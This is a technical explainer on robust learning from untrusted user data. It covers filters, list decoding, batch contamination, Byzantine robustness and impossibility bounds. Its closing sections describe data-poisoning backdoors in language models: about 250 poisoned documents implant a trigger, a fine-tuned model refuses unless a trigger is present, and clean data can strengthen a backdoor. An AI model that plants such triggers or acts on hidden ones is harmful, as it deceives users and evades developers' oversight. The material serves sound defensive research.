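Even with unlimited memory, SEVER might not suit such a model. Diakonikolas and colleagues write that SEVER's main assumption is that the honest gradients have a small top singular value, and that real data often have a few large singular values and many small ones. Suppose the honest gradients have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in every other. The covariance bound must then be σ² = 100, which raises the permitted error at ε = 1% from about 0.1 to about 1. If the operator sets a lower threshold,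 the filter starts to remove the honest examples that produce the large variance.

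## Mostly bad data, trusted samples and data grouped by user

The filter and SEVER both assume that most of the data are honest. Once half the data are false, no single estimate is reliable, as with the ten numbers split between 6 and 1,006. If the honest share is smaller still, the adversary can build several false datasets that look as plausible as the honest one. Suppose the honest share, α, is 20%, and the honest points follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The adversary can make four copies of the honest cluster, centred at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, and the statistician can't tell which of the five clusters is honest.

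The statistician can still accept several answers instead of one, or look for extra information, such as a few data points known to be good or a record of which points came from the same person.

### A short list of answers

With five identical clusters, an algorithm can report all five means. This approach is called list-decodable learning, which Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced in 2008. The algorithm returns a short list of candidates, and at least one of them must be nearly right.

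Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, showed that this is possible in high dimensions. Suppose the honest points satisfy a covariance bound σ² and there are at least d/α points in total. Their efficient algorithm then returns on the order of 1/α candidates, and the best one lies within order

σ√(log(2/α)/α)

of the true mean. At α = 20%, with constants set to one, that means five candidates and an error of 3.4σ. This is about ten times the error for 10% false data, but it doesn't grow with the dimension. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical honest point can lie 100σ from the mean, so picking data points at random would give far worse candidates.

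The algorithm starts by giving every data point its own estimate of the mean, and it requires all these estimates to lie inside one small ellipsoid. Bad points can then influence the good points' estimates only by changing the ellipsoid's shape. The algorithm detects and removes points that stretch the ellipsoid a lot. It then clusters the remaining estimates, repeats the procedure within each cluster, and returns one candidate per cluster.

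*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) gives a counting argument for why the list can be short when the honest data are Gaussian. Every plausible candidate needs a cluster around it containing 20% of the data. If the candidates are far enough apart, at least half of each cluster lies closer to its own centre than to any other. Eleven such candidates would need at least 11 × 10% = 110% of the data, so there can be at most ten.

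The adversary can also blur the clusters together. In one dimension, they can arrange the false points so that the whole dataset's density is flat over a range of ten standard deviations and falls off at the ends like a bell curve. An honest cluster with 20% of the data would fit anywhere in that range. Five evenly spaced candidates cover the range to within one standard deviation, and halving that error takes ten candidates.

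In high dimensions, greater accuracy requires a much longer list of candidates. Chen and colleagues prove that an error of δ standard deviations requires about e^(log²(1/α)/δ²) candidates, up to a constant in the exponent. At α = 20%, with that constant set to one, this is 13 candidates for δ = 1, about 32,000 for δ = 0.5, and 10¹¹² for δ = 0.1. These numbers don't depend on the dimension, but the sample that their algorithm needs grows exponentially with the length of the list, so only short lists with rough answers are feasible in practice.

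### Choosing with trusted data

A developer who can release only one model has to choose from the list. In the semi-verified setting, which Charikar and colleagues also introduced, the statistician has a few extra points known to come from the honest distribution. If the clusters are 1,000 apart, one such point is enough to identify the right cluster.

If two candidates are closer together, the statistician can project the trusted points onto the line between them and see which candidate their average is nearer to. Suppose the candidates are two standard deviations apart and one of them is exactly right. A single trusted point is nearer to the wrong one 16% of the time, but the average of ten is nearer to it only 0.08% of the time. The chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of trusted points, and m candidates form fewer than m² pairs, so a constant multiple of log m trusted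 points is enough.

For five candidates, this is a handful of trusted points. Reaching an error of 3.4σ in 10,000 dimensions with trusted data alone would take about 870. The saving is greater for smaller errors. For Gaussian data and an error of 0.5, Chen and colleagues' formula gives about 40 trusted points instead of 40,000, although the untrusted sample would have to be impossibly large.

These results cover few of the models that developers train. The list guarantee requires the loss on each example to be strongly convex, which rules out neural networks. For some other convex losses, Charikar and colleagues show that one verified example can be enough to choose the weights, but the error bound may be too weak to be useful. In logistic regression, for example, the bound allows an excess loss of order 1/√α, or 2.2 at α = 20%, while a model with all its weights at zero has a loss of only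 0.69.

The trusted points must also come from the same distribution as the honest data. Conversations that a developer's staff write and check may all be honest and still differ from what users write.

### Counting bad users instead of bad points

A chat service usually knows which account each message came from. Qiao and Valiant (2017) use this kind of information in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. Their model is called batch contamination, and in it each user supplies a batch of at least k points. Honest users draw their points independently from the same distribution, or nearly the same one. A share ε of the users is bad and can supply anything, even after seeing the honest batches. The motivating example is a phone keyboard that learns corrections from what people type, where a group of users might try to make it produce embarrassing corrections.

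Suppose each user supplies k = 100 numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, and 5% of users are bad. Replacing each user's data with their average leaves the contamination fraction at 5% but reduces the standard deviation of the honest values from 1 to 1/√100 = 0.1. With many users, the median of these averages is off by at most 0.007 under Huber contamination and 0.013 under strong contamination, compared with 0.07 and 0.13 without grouping. If the true mean is 0, a single false point near −2 looks ordinary, but a user whose 100 points average −2 is 20 standard deviations from the mean.

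Collecting more ratings from each user also limits how far bad users can distort an approval rate. If each user gives one rating and 5% of users are bad, the bad users can make a true approval rate of 50% indistinguishable from one of 55.3%. If each user gives 100 ratings, the statistician can also see how the number of positive ratings varies between users. For honest users with an approval rate of 50%, this number has a standard deviation of 5. The bad users can then disguise a difference of only about 0.7 percentage points.

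In general, Qiao and Valiant prove that the error can be as small as order ε/√k in total variation distance, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their proof that this error is achievable requires ε below 1/900, though they note that this limit can be relaxed slightly. Their main algorithm is also slow, because it estimates the probability of every subset of the possible answers, and 50 possible words have about 10¹⁵ subsets. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) and *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) present efficient algorithms. According to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), the second algorithm needs about n/ε² users for n possible words, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, that is 20,000 users for 50 words and ε = 5%.

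The gain of √k requires the bad data to be confined to a minority of users. If 5% of every user's points were false and lay near −2, every user's average would move by about −0.1, and grouping would not help. Each honest user's points must also be independent. If someone's 100 points are nearly copies of one another, their average varies about as much as a single point. ε is now the share of accounts that are bad, which an attacker can raise by opening more accounts.

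Grouping data by user limits the influence of very active users. Suppose the bad 5% of users write half of all messages, so that half the data points are bad. If the operator takes 100 messages from each user, the bad fraction ε is still 5%. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) combines batches with list decoding to handle cases where most users are bad.

### When honest users differ

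Qiao and Valiant allow each honest user's distribution to differ from the target by up to a distance η. The worst-case error is then at least η + ε/(2√(2k)). With ε = 5% and k = 100 points per user, the second term is only 0.18 percentage points. If η is 2 percentage points, it accounts for most of this minimum error, and collecting more points from each user doesn't reduce η.

*Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm that comes close to this limit, with an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)/k) + η. The algorithm tolerates more variance between users to allow for differences among honest users, which also makes bad users harder to detect. The operator has to know a bound on η in advance.

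When users differ, a developer may want a separate model for each of them. Multi-task learning estimates parameters for each user while borrowing information from the others. Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, study this problem when a share ε of the users is bad. They consider both the personal parameters and a shared set that minimises the average loss. With N users and k points each, they prove that no method can guarantee an error in the shared parameters below order

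√(d/(kN)) + √ε · h + ε/√k

Here h measures how far users' expected gradients typically lie from the overall average. The term √ε · h doesn't shrink with more users or more points per user. With ε = 5%, k = 100 and h = 0.5, it is 0.11, while ε/√k is 0.005. The √ε · h term is larger whenever h exceeds √(ε/k), which is 0.022 for these values of ε and k.

Many existing methods do much worse than this limit. Tian and colleagues prove that some popular approaches have a worst-case error of order ε√(d/k) even when honest users don't differ at all. One pulls each user's estimate towards a shared centre, and another scores each user separately and drops the worst. In 10,000 dimensions, with the same ε and k, ε√(d/k) is 0.5 instead of 0.005. As with distance pruning and the geometric median, small errors in many coordinates add up.

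Tian and colleagues avoid this by filtering the users' average gradients at each step of gradient descent. An ordinary filter must be given the expected variation of the honest values, but this algorithm can estimate it from the spread of points within each user's batch. It computes a covariance matrix for each user and averages the matrices that are similar to many others. It then looks for directions in which the users' averages vary more than this averaged matrix predicts. For the personal models, the algorithm follows the shared gradient unless a user's own gradient differs from it by more than a threshold.

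The algorithm reaches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, if each user supplies at least about d points. With fewer points, its error bound has an extra term of about ε√d/k, which is 0.05 in the example. This term matters most when there are enough users to make the sampling error, √(d/(kN)), smaller than it. With a million users, the sampling error is 0.01. The theory also assumes that the loss is strongly convex near the best parameters.

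A simulated regression had 40 users with 50 points each, 50 dimensions and 20% bad users. With moderate disagreement among the honest users, the algorithm's error in the shared parameters was 0.35, compared with 0.42 for the best competing method, 0.83 for the coordinate-wise median and 13 for the plain average.

Tian and colleagues also used phone-sensor data from 30 volunteers to train classifiers that recognise when someone is sitting. After they corrupted the data of a quarter of the volunteers, their method's error on the others was 2.3%, compared with 4.7% for trimmed means, 5.9% for training on each person separately and 14.9% for pooling everyone's data. With no corruption, its error was 2.1%, slightly worse than the 1.9% of a simple method that pulls each model towards the average. The attacks were crude, with reversed labels or coefficients and large shifts in the inputs, so these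 results are little evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who adapts to the filter.

### Heavy tails and unequal batches

Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, estimate a one-dimensional mean from users' batches, adding noise to protect privacy. Apart from the errors due to privacy and sampling, they confirm the rate ε/√k for Gaussian data, up to logarithmic factors. Their method for this case doesn't require knowing ε. Each user votes for an interval near their own average, and the winning interval gives a rough location for the mean. The algorithm then moves any average beyond a fixed distance from this location back to that distance, and takes the mean of the results.

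If the honest data have bounded variance but possibly heavy tails, the error rises to order √(ε/k). At ε = 5% and k = 100, that is 0.022 instead of 0.005. If the honest data also have four bounded moments, the Gaussian rate still holds at these values, because averaging 100 points makes extreme values much rarer. The tails determine the error only when ε falls below about 1%.

Users also supply different amounts of data. Ng and colleagues prove that for Gaussian data the best achievable error depends, up to logarithmic factors, on the single most informative group of users with similar batch sizes and privacy requirements. Suppose 1,000 users supply 100 points each, ten million supply one point each, and 5% of the users in each group are bad. Ignoring privacy, the first group alone gives an error of about 0.005, while the second alone gives about 0.05, however large it is. A statistician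 can therefore discard the second group, which holds 99% of the data, and lose little accuracy.

This relies on every user being equally likely to be bad, whatever the size of their batch. If an attacker knew that only the 1,000 most active users counted, they could build up accounts with long histories. If 500 such accounts joined 950 honest users and 50 bad ones, ε in that group would rise from 5% to 37%.

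## Honest users who differ, and models with many parameters

Filters can find bad users because honest users resemble one another. When honest users disagree, a bad user can pass for an honest one with unusual views. Tian and colleagues proved that this adds an error of order √ε · h, which more data can't remove. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that no method can make a large model trained on user data both highly accurate and secure.

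### The case against learning from users

The paper's argument rests on three features of large models. First, developers train them on text from ordinary users because vetted text is scarce. By its estimate, all the world's books hold about 10¹³ words, while a billion people who each write 300 words a day produce 10¹⁵ in a decade. Second, the models have very many parameters, which seem to help them memorize rare facts. Third, users complete phrases such as "my name is" or "vaccines are" in different ways, however much data each supplies.

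Users' gradients also differ because each user has little data. If the gradient of one message has variance σ² in each of d directions, the average over m messages typically lies σ√(d/m) from that user's true mean. With 100 messages and a billion parameters, that distance is about 3,200σ, so even two users with identical views would produce very different gradients.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues then note that averaging is a simple kind of training, so a method that could secure every kind of training could also secure mean estimation. This rules out a fully general defence, although a particular model might be easier to protect.

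Their theorem concerns N users, of whom f are bad, and assumes that every honest vector has length at most Δ. No estimator can guarantee a squared error below

f²Δ²/(2(N − f)²)

To prove this, choose a direction u of length 1. Let N − f users report −Δu and the other f report +Δu. This dataset has two possible explanations:

- If the f users at +Δu are bad, the honest mean is −Δu.
- If f of the users at −Δu are bad, the honest users are the remaining N − 2f at −Δu and the f at +Δu. Their mean is −Δu + (2f/(N − f))Δu.

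The two means are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart. The estimator returns the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it is off by at least half that distance, fΔ/(N − f). The squared error is then at least f²Δ²/(N − f)², which is twice the bound in the theorem.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of one bad user in 1,000 and a model with 10¹² parameters. They assume Δ is about √d, or one million. The error is then at least 1,000,000/999, or about 1,001, and its square is about 10⁶, the figure in the paper. The theorem as stated has an extra factor of two and gives half that.

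### How much the bound matters

The error of 10⁶ is a squared distance, so the distance itself is about 1,000, or 0.1% of the radius Δ, which is a million. An operator can nearly match this bound by shortening every vector longer than Δ to length Δ and averaging the results. The bad users then move the average by at most 2fΔ/N, or 2,000 in the example. In the worst case, therefore, a more sophisticated estimator can improve on this simple defence by only about a factor of two.

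An error of 0.1% of the radius matters more when the average gradient is short. In the proof, the honest average is about as long as Δ, so the error changes a training step by only 0.1%. But suppose 999 users report zero and one reports Δu. The honest mean is either 0 or about 1,000u, depending on whether that one user is honest, so the operator can't tell whether the weights should move at all. A similar problem can arise late in training, when the honest gradients nearly cancel.

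The proof uses a single direction, and the number of parameters affects the bound only through the assumption that Δ grows like √d. Developers often cap the length of each gradient at a fixed value. With a cap of 1, the bound is 0.001 for a model of any size.

The bound is also a special case of the rate σ√ε for honest data with bounded covariance. In the second explanation of the dataset, a fraction of about ε of the honest users lies 2Δ from the rest, so the honest variance along u is about 4εΔ². Then σ is about 2Δ√ε and σ√ε is about 2εΔ, which matches the theorem up to a factor of two.

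The theorem's worst case therefore occurs when honest users disagree along a single direction. Suppose instead that honest vectors of length Δ spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. Their total variance is about Δ², far more than the 4εΔ² in the proof's dataset, but the variance in each direction is only about Δ²/k. A filter's error is then of order Δ√(ε/k), provided it has about k/ε vectors. The table shows the error and the number of vectors needed for Δ = 10⁶ and ε = 0.1%, with constants set to one and logarithms ignored.

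| Directions of disagreement (k) | Filter's error | Vectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 316 | 10⁷ |
| 10⁶ | 32 | 10⁹ |
| 10⁹ | 1 | 10¹² |
| 10¹² | 0.03 | 10¹⁵ |

Below about 250 directions, limiting the vectors' lengths gives the better guarantee. With many more directions the permitted error becomes tiny, but no service has enough users to supply a trillion vectors. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be secure when most users are honest, similar to each other and able to supply plenty of data. Their case depends on language users being too different from each other for this, and the theorem doesn't measure how different they are or in how many directions.

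### From harmful gradients to harmful data

So far a bad user could submit any vector, but a chat user submits text. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that this kind of restriction limits attackers less than it seems to in personalized federated learning, where users keep their data, send updates to a server, and each get a model of their own. If such a system learns reliably from honest data, an attacker can replace any gradient attack with a set of poisoned examples. As *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes the construction, the attacker works backwards from the model they want, generating random inputs and labeling them as that model would.

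In linear regression, one example can produce any gradient. With weights α, input x and response y, the gradient of half the squared error is (α·x − y)x. An attacker who wants the gradient g submits x = g and y = α·g − 1, so the term in brackets is 1 and the gradient is g. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) uses this to show that, under ordinary averaging, one example can make any chosen weights minimize the training loss. Restricting the allowed inputs, for example to images with ordinary pixel values, blocks this one-example attack.

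Neural networks have no such general formula. The equivalence proof relies on assumptions such as convexity, and a chat user can submit only text and cannot see the weights. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) also finds that arbitrary gradients harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned examples do. Results about arbitrary gradients may therefore overstate how much harm chat users can do.

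### Any target for a large linear model

Limiting the error of each gradient does not always limit the error of the trained model. Hoang studied linear and logistic regression with D parameters, H honest examples and P poisoned ones. The operator combines the gradients with either the geometric median or the clipped mean, which shortens long gradients before averaging. If

D ≥ 169H²/P²

the attacker can pick any target weights and find poisoned examples that make the target a stationary point. At a stationary point the combined gradient is zero, so training that arrives there stops. The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 2/D over the honest data. It assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, that D is at least 1,024, and that H is at least 6,272 · D · ln D.

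The attack on linear regression is easy to carry out. The attacker draws inputs from the same distribution as the honest ones and labels each with the target model's prediction. The target model fits these examples perfectly, so their gradients are zero at its weights.

Each gradient pulls the geometric median towards itself with a force of one unit, so the P poisoned gradients at zero can hold the median there against a pull of up to P units. Each of the H honest gradients pulls along its own input vector. In many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the weights ought to move, so most of the honest pull cancels out. Hoang proves that the total honest pull is at most 13H/√D, so P = 13H/√D poisoned examples are enough to hold the median at zero.

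This corresponds to a bad share of about 13/√D, but the attack can work with a smaller share than the proof requires. In linear regression without noise, the useful part of an honest pull averages about 0.8/√D, so with enough data the attack works at a bad share of 0.8/√D.

| Parameters (D) | Share in the theorem, 13/√D | Share by direct calculation, 0.8/√D | Honest examples the theorem requires |
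|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1.3% | 0.08% | 9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁹ | 0.04% | 0.0025% | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹² | 0.0013% | 0.00008% | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |

The required number of examples is unrealistic for the larger models. With fewer examples, the honest pulls cancel less completely, so the proof requires a larger share of bad data. For a billion parameters and a trillion honest examples, that share is about 0.07%.

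The theorem also does not show that training will reach the attacker's target. With the geometric median and noise-free linear data, a model that starts at the true weights stays there. The true weights are also a stationary point, because every honest gradient is zero there and the honest examples outnumber the poisoned ones.

Hoang's experiments used two other aggregation rules, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values in each coordinate before averaging. On synthetic data with 5,000 honest examples, adding parameters first reduced the error and then raised it above that of an untrained model. With the trimmed mean, two false gradients among 5,002 seriously damaged linear regression. The best number of parameters fell as the number of false gradients rose. Tests on images of digits and clothing showed the same pattern with at most 1% contamination.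 The attacker inserted gradients directly in all these tests, so the tests don't show that poisoned examples would do as much harm.

An attacker who controls only the labels is much weaker. Hoang's attack also requires choosing the inputs, and the paper suggests that flipping labels does about √D times less harm in high dimensions. This would help a service whose bad users can rate answers but not choose the prompts.

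For neural networks that choose among Y possible labels, Hoang argues informally that the danger begins when D is around Y · H²/P². If so, a bad share of about 0.03% would put a language model with a trillion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at risk, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is a conjecture, and Hoang expects the real threshold for D to be higher, since gradients in a trained network don't point evenly in all directions.

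### Whether the filter escapes Hoang's theorem

The geometric median's error is already known to grow with √d, and the clipped mean also limits gradients only by their length. Hoang leaves open whether the result extends to all robust aggregation rules. A short calculation for linear regression indicates that the result does not extend to a variance filter.

Suppose the honest inputs are standard normal and the attacker's target lies at distance r from the true weights. At the target, the honest gradients have a mean of length r and a variance of at most 2r² in any direction. If 0.1% of the gradients are false, they must average 999r in the direction opposite the honest mean to bring the overall mean to zero. This raises the variance along that direction to about 1,000r², which the filter detects.

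More generally, if a filter's error is at most 3σ√ε, it is at most 3 · √2 · r · √ε here. This is smaller than r when ε is below 1/18, or 5.6%, so the estimated gradient can't be zero at the attacker's target. This limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

The number of examples the filter needs does grow with the number of parameters D. It needs about D/ε examples, which is 10¹² for a billion parameters and ε = 0.1%. With only 10 million examples, chance alone raises the variance of the honest gradients in some directions to at least 100r². A filter that tolerates this much variance loses its guarantee by ε = 1% at the latest, because σ√ε is then as large as r. The geometric median does worse, since poisoning about 0.03% of the examples is enough to hold it at the target under the same conditions.

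However, a large model's updates may vary mostly in a few directions. The number of examples the filter needs then depends on the effective rank instead of D, as in the bounds by Oliveira and colleagues. If the honest gradients vary mainly in 10,000 directions, about 10 million examples are enough at ε = 0.1%, even for a model with a billion parameters. But for the same total disagreement, having fewer directions increases the variance in each, which makes the error larger.

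A developer can also reduce the dimension, for example by training only a small LoRA module. Hoang's experiments support doing this when the data are poisoned, but a model with fewer trainable parameters may learn less from its honest users.

### A lower breakdown point

Research on Byzantine-robust learning studies systems in which some participants may send arbitrary gradients. If honest participants have identical data, the best possible breakdown point is one half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that disagreement lowers it. They assume that, for any weights, the honest gradients' average squared distance from their mean is at most

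G² + B² · (length of the mean)²

G measures the disagreement that remains when the mean gradient is zero, and B measures how much the disagreement grows with the mean gradient. The breakdown point is then 1/(2 + B²).

A dataset with ten users shows why. Eight report a gradient of 0, one reports +a and one reports −a, and one of these last two is bad. The honest mean is either a/9 or −a/9, so the operator can't tell which way to move the weights. In both cases the honest gradients' average squared distance from their mean is eight times the square of that mean, so B² = 8 and G = 0. Since a can be as large as the attacker likes, the error has no limit even with only one bad user in ten, as the formula predicts.

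*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives a worst-case bound on B² of 2(L/μ − 1), where L is the largest curvature of any honest user's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. If L/μ is 50, B² could be as high as 98, and 1% of users could then cause a breakdown. If the average loss is nearly flat in some direction, μ is very small and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

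Actual disagreement may be much milder. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) calculates G and B for regression instead of assuming them. In linear regression, B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of new examples each user supplies per round. With enough examples per round, training can tolerate any fixed share of bad users below one half. The remaining squared error is roughly the bad share times the average squared difference between honest users' true parameters, and more data doesn't reduce it. The proof assumes that users draw fresh data in every round and that their inputs have the same covariance.

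Two other papers from 2026 confirm that this remaining error is hard to avoid. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves a lower bound using two honest participants and a model with one parameter, so the error doesn't require high dimension. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) studies Muon, an optimizer that evens out the singular values of each weight matrix's update. Averaging gradients over recent steps reduces the sampling noise, but neither averaging nor changing the step size removes the term in the paper's error bound that comes from disagreement among honest users. Under one set of assumptions, this term grows with the square root of the bad share, so cutting that share a hundredfold lowers the term only tenfold.

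Many of these guarantees sum disagreement over all directions, which makes them pessimistic for large models. Toso and colleagues call an aggregation rule robust if its squared error is at most κ times the honest gradients' average squared distance from their mean. The best achievable κ is of the same order as the share of bad users. If the honest gradients have variance 1 in each of 10¹² directions and 0.1% of users are bad, this definition allows an error of about 31,600. A filter with enough data would have an error of about 0.03.

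*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) proposes a rule that uses the top eigenvalue instead. It examines every group of n − f users, picks the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest top eigenvalue, and averages that group's gradients. The operator doesn't need to know the honest variance in advance, but the search is extremely slow, with 1.7 × 10¹³ groups to check when 10 of 100 users are bad.

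Bucketing takes much less computation. The operator puts users into small random groups and averages each group's gradients before applying a robust rule, which evens out some of the differences among honest users. But one bad user can spoil a group's average. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that pairing users can lower the breakdown point from 50% to 25%, since 25 bad users out of 100 can spoil 25 of the 50 pairs.

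A filter can cope with considerable disagreement among honest users, at least in small models. Tian and colleagues also varied the amount of disagreement in their simulated regression. Between complete agreement and the strongest disagreement, their filter's error in the shared parameters rose from 0.18 to 0.72, while the coordinate-wise median's error rose from 0.41 to 1.71. Much of the filter's increase would have occurred without any bad users, because the average of the 32 honest users' parameters would then be about 0.5 from the true centre. Tian and colleagues used the same crude attack throughout, so a bad user who imitated an honest minority might have done more damage.

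## Harm confined to rare inputs

The guarantees so far limit the error of an average, such as the mean gradient or the mean loss over honest inputs. An attacker may care only about inputs that honest users almost never send, such as prompts containing a particular phrase. A backdoor triggered by that phrase can leave the model's average behaviour almost unchanged. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats an attack's success rate and the model's performance on clean inputs as separate measures.

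### Average error and conditional error

Suppose a model answers 2% of ordinary prompts wrongly. A certain phrase occurs in one prompt in a million, and the model gets every prompt that contains it wrong. Its overall error rate is then

0.02 × 0.999999 + 1 × 0.000001 = 0.02000098

instead of 0.02. A developer who tests the model on 10,000 random prompts has only a 1% chance of including the phrase even once. But the phrase is rare only among honest users. An attacker can type it at any time, or put it on a web page that the model will read.

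If a share p of inputs contain the phrase, an extra loss of e on those inputs adds only pe to the average loss. A theorem that limits the average excess loss to Δ therefore limits the excess loss on those inputs only to Δ/p. In the earlier example with a strongly convex loss, SEVER's bound was 0.02. If one input in a million contains the phrase, that bound allows an excess loss of up to 20,000 on those inputs.

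SEVER also bounds the distance between the learned weights and the best ones, but this bound is no more useful here. It is of order σ√ε/ξ, where ξ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. Suppose a linear regression has an input that is 1 when the phrase is present and 0 otherwise. The curvature along that input's weight is p, so ξ is at most one in a million. With σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the bound allows the weights to be 100,000 away from the best ones.

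The adversary can also concentrate all their data on one rare kind of input. If a phrase appears in about ten of ten million honest examples and the adversary adds 250 examples containing it, the adversary's share ε is 0.0025% of the whole dataset but 96% of the examples with the phrase. This is far above one half, so those examples alone can't reveal the correct response. In general, an adversary who controls a share ε of the data can outnumber honest users on any kind of input that is rarer than ε.

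### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. In each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

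The poisoned documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on 260 billion tokens. Earlier research had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training text, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

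In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch. The researchers suspect that it requires a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

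Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted a formula to the results that puts 80% success at about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000, though they caution that other formulas could fit as well. When they planted the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples achieved over 80% success at all three dataset sizes they tried.

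Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In one Pythia run, with five poisoned batches near the end of a 143,000-batch schedule, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Training directly against the planted behaviour works faster, but the operator has to know what kind of behaviour to train against. After training on 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo worked less than 30% of the time.

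The planted behaviours were simple, and the largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. A more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions only in a particular situation, might take more documents to plant. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the full safety training of a released model.

### Why the count matters more than the share

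A simple model shows how a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough. Suppose the trigger phrase has its own weight, and each poisoned example closes 1% of the remaining gap between that weight and the attacker's target. After 100 poisoned examples, the weight has moved 63% of the way, and after 250 it has moved 92%. Clean examples don't contain the phrase, so their gradients for this weight are zero, and the result is the same whether there are a thousand of them or a billion.

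In a neural network, different inputs share weights, so training on clean data can gradually undo the change made by poisoned examples, as it did in the experiments. The simple model also predicts that larger training steps reduce the number of poisoned examples needed. When Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate sixteenfold, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20.

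This argument holds only if honest data almost never contain the trigger. Fendley and colleagues also describe attacks in which the trigger is a concept, such as any discussion of politics. Suppose one document in 10,000 is about the chosen topic. If honest documents are as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model's training data include about 15,500 honest documents on the topic, and 250 false ones make up only 1.6% of the total. The attacker would then probably need more poisoned documents as the dataset grows.

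These results are consistent with the theorems of robust statistics, which limit how far an adversary can move an average. For a mean with bounded covariance, the optimal error is of order σ√ε, which is about 0.0013σ at ε = 0.00016%. An average error that small is compatible with what Souly and colleagues observed. Their attack barely moves the average, since the poisoned models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

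### Clean data can strengthen weak poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data makes the backdoor stronger. If a fixed number of poisoned examples works at any dilution, the expected worst case is that adding clean data has no effect.

The simplest case is a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Its training set contained 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. After training, the network classified 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when they had the patch. Clarke and colleagues then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. This reduced the poisoned share ε from 20% to 4.3%, but the rate of misclassification as 7 rose from 9.8% to 60.5%. When they instead added 9,000 images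 of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the rate fell from 9.8% to 6.2%.

In the first dataset, every digit from 0 to 4 had both the patch and the label 7, so the network could learn to associate the label with either the digit's shape or the patch. The added images helped the attack because they included digits from 0 to 4 without the patch and with their correct labels, so only the patch could explain the 7s.

Language models showed the same effect. Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from another copy of itself through such data. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, a model fine-tuned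 on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps had no such effect.

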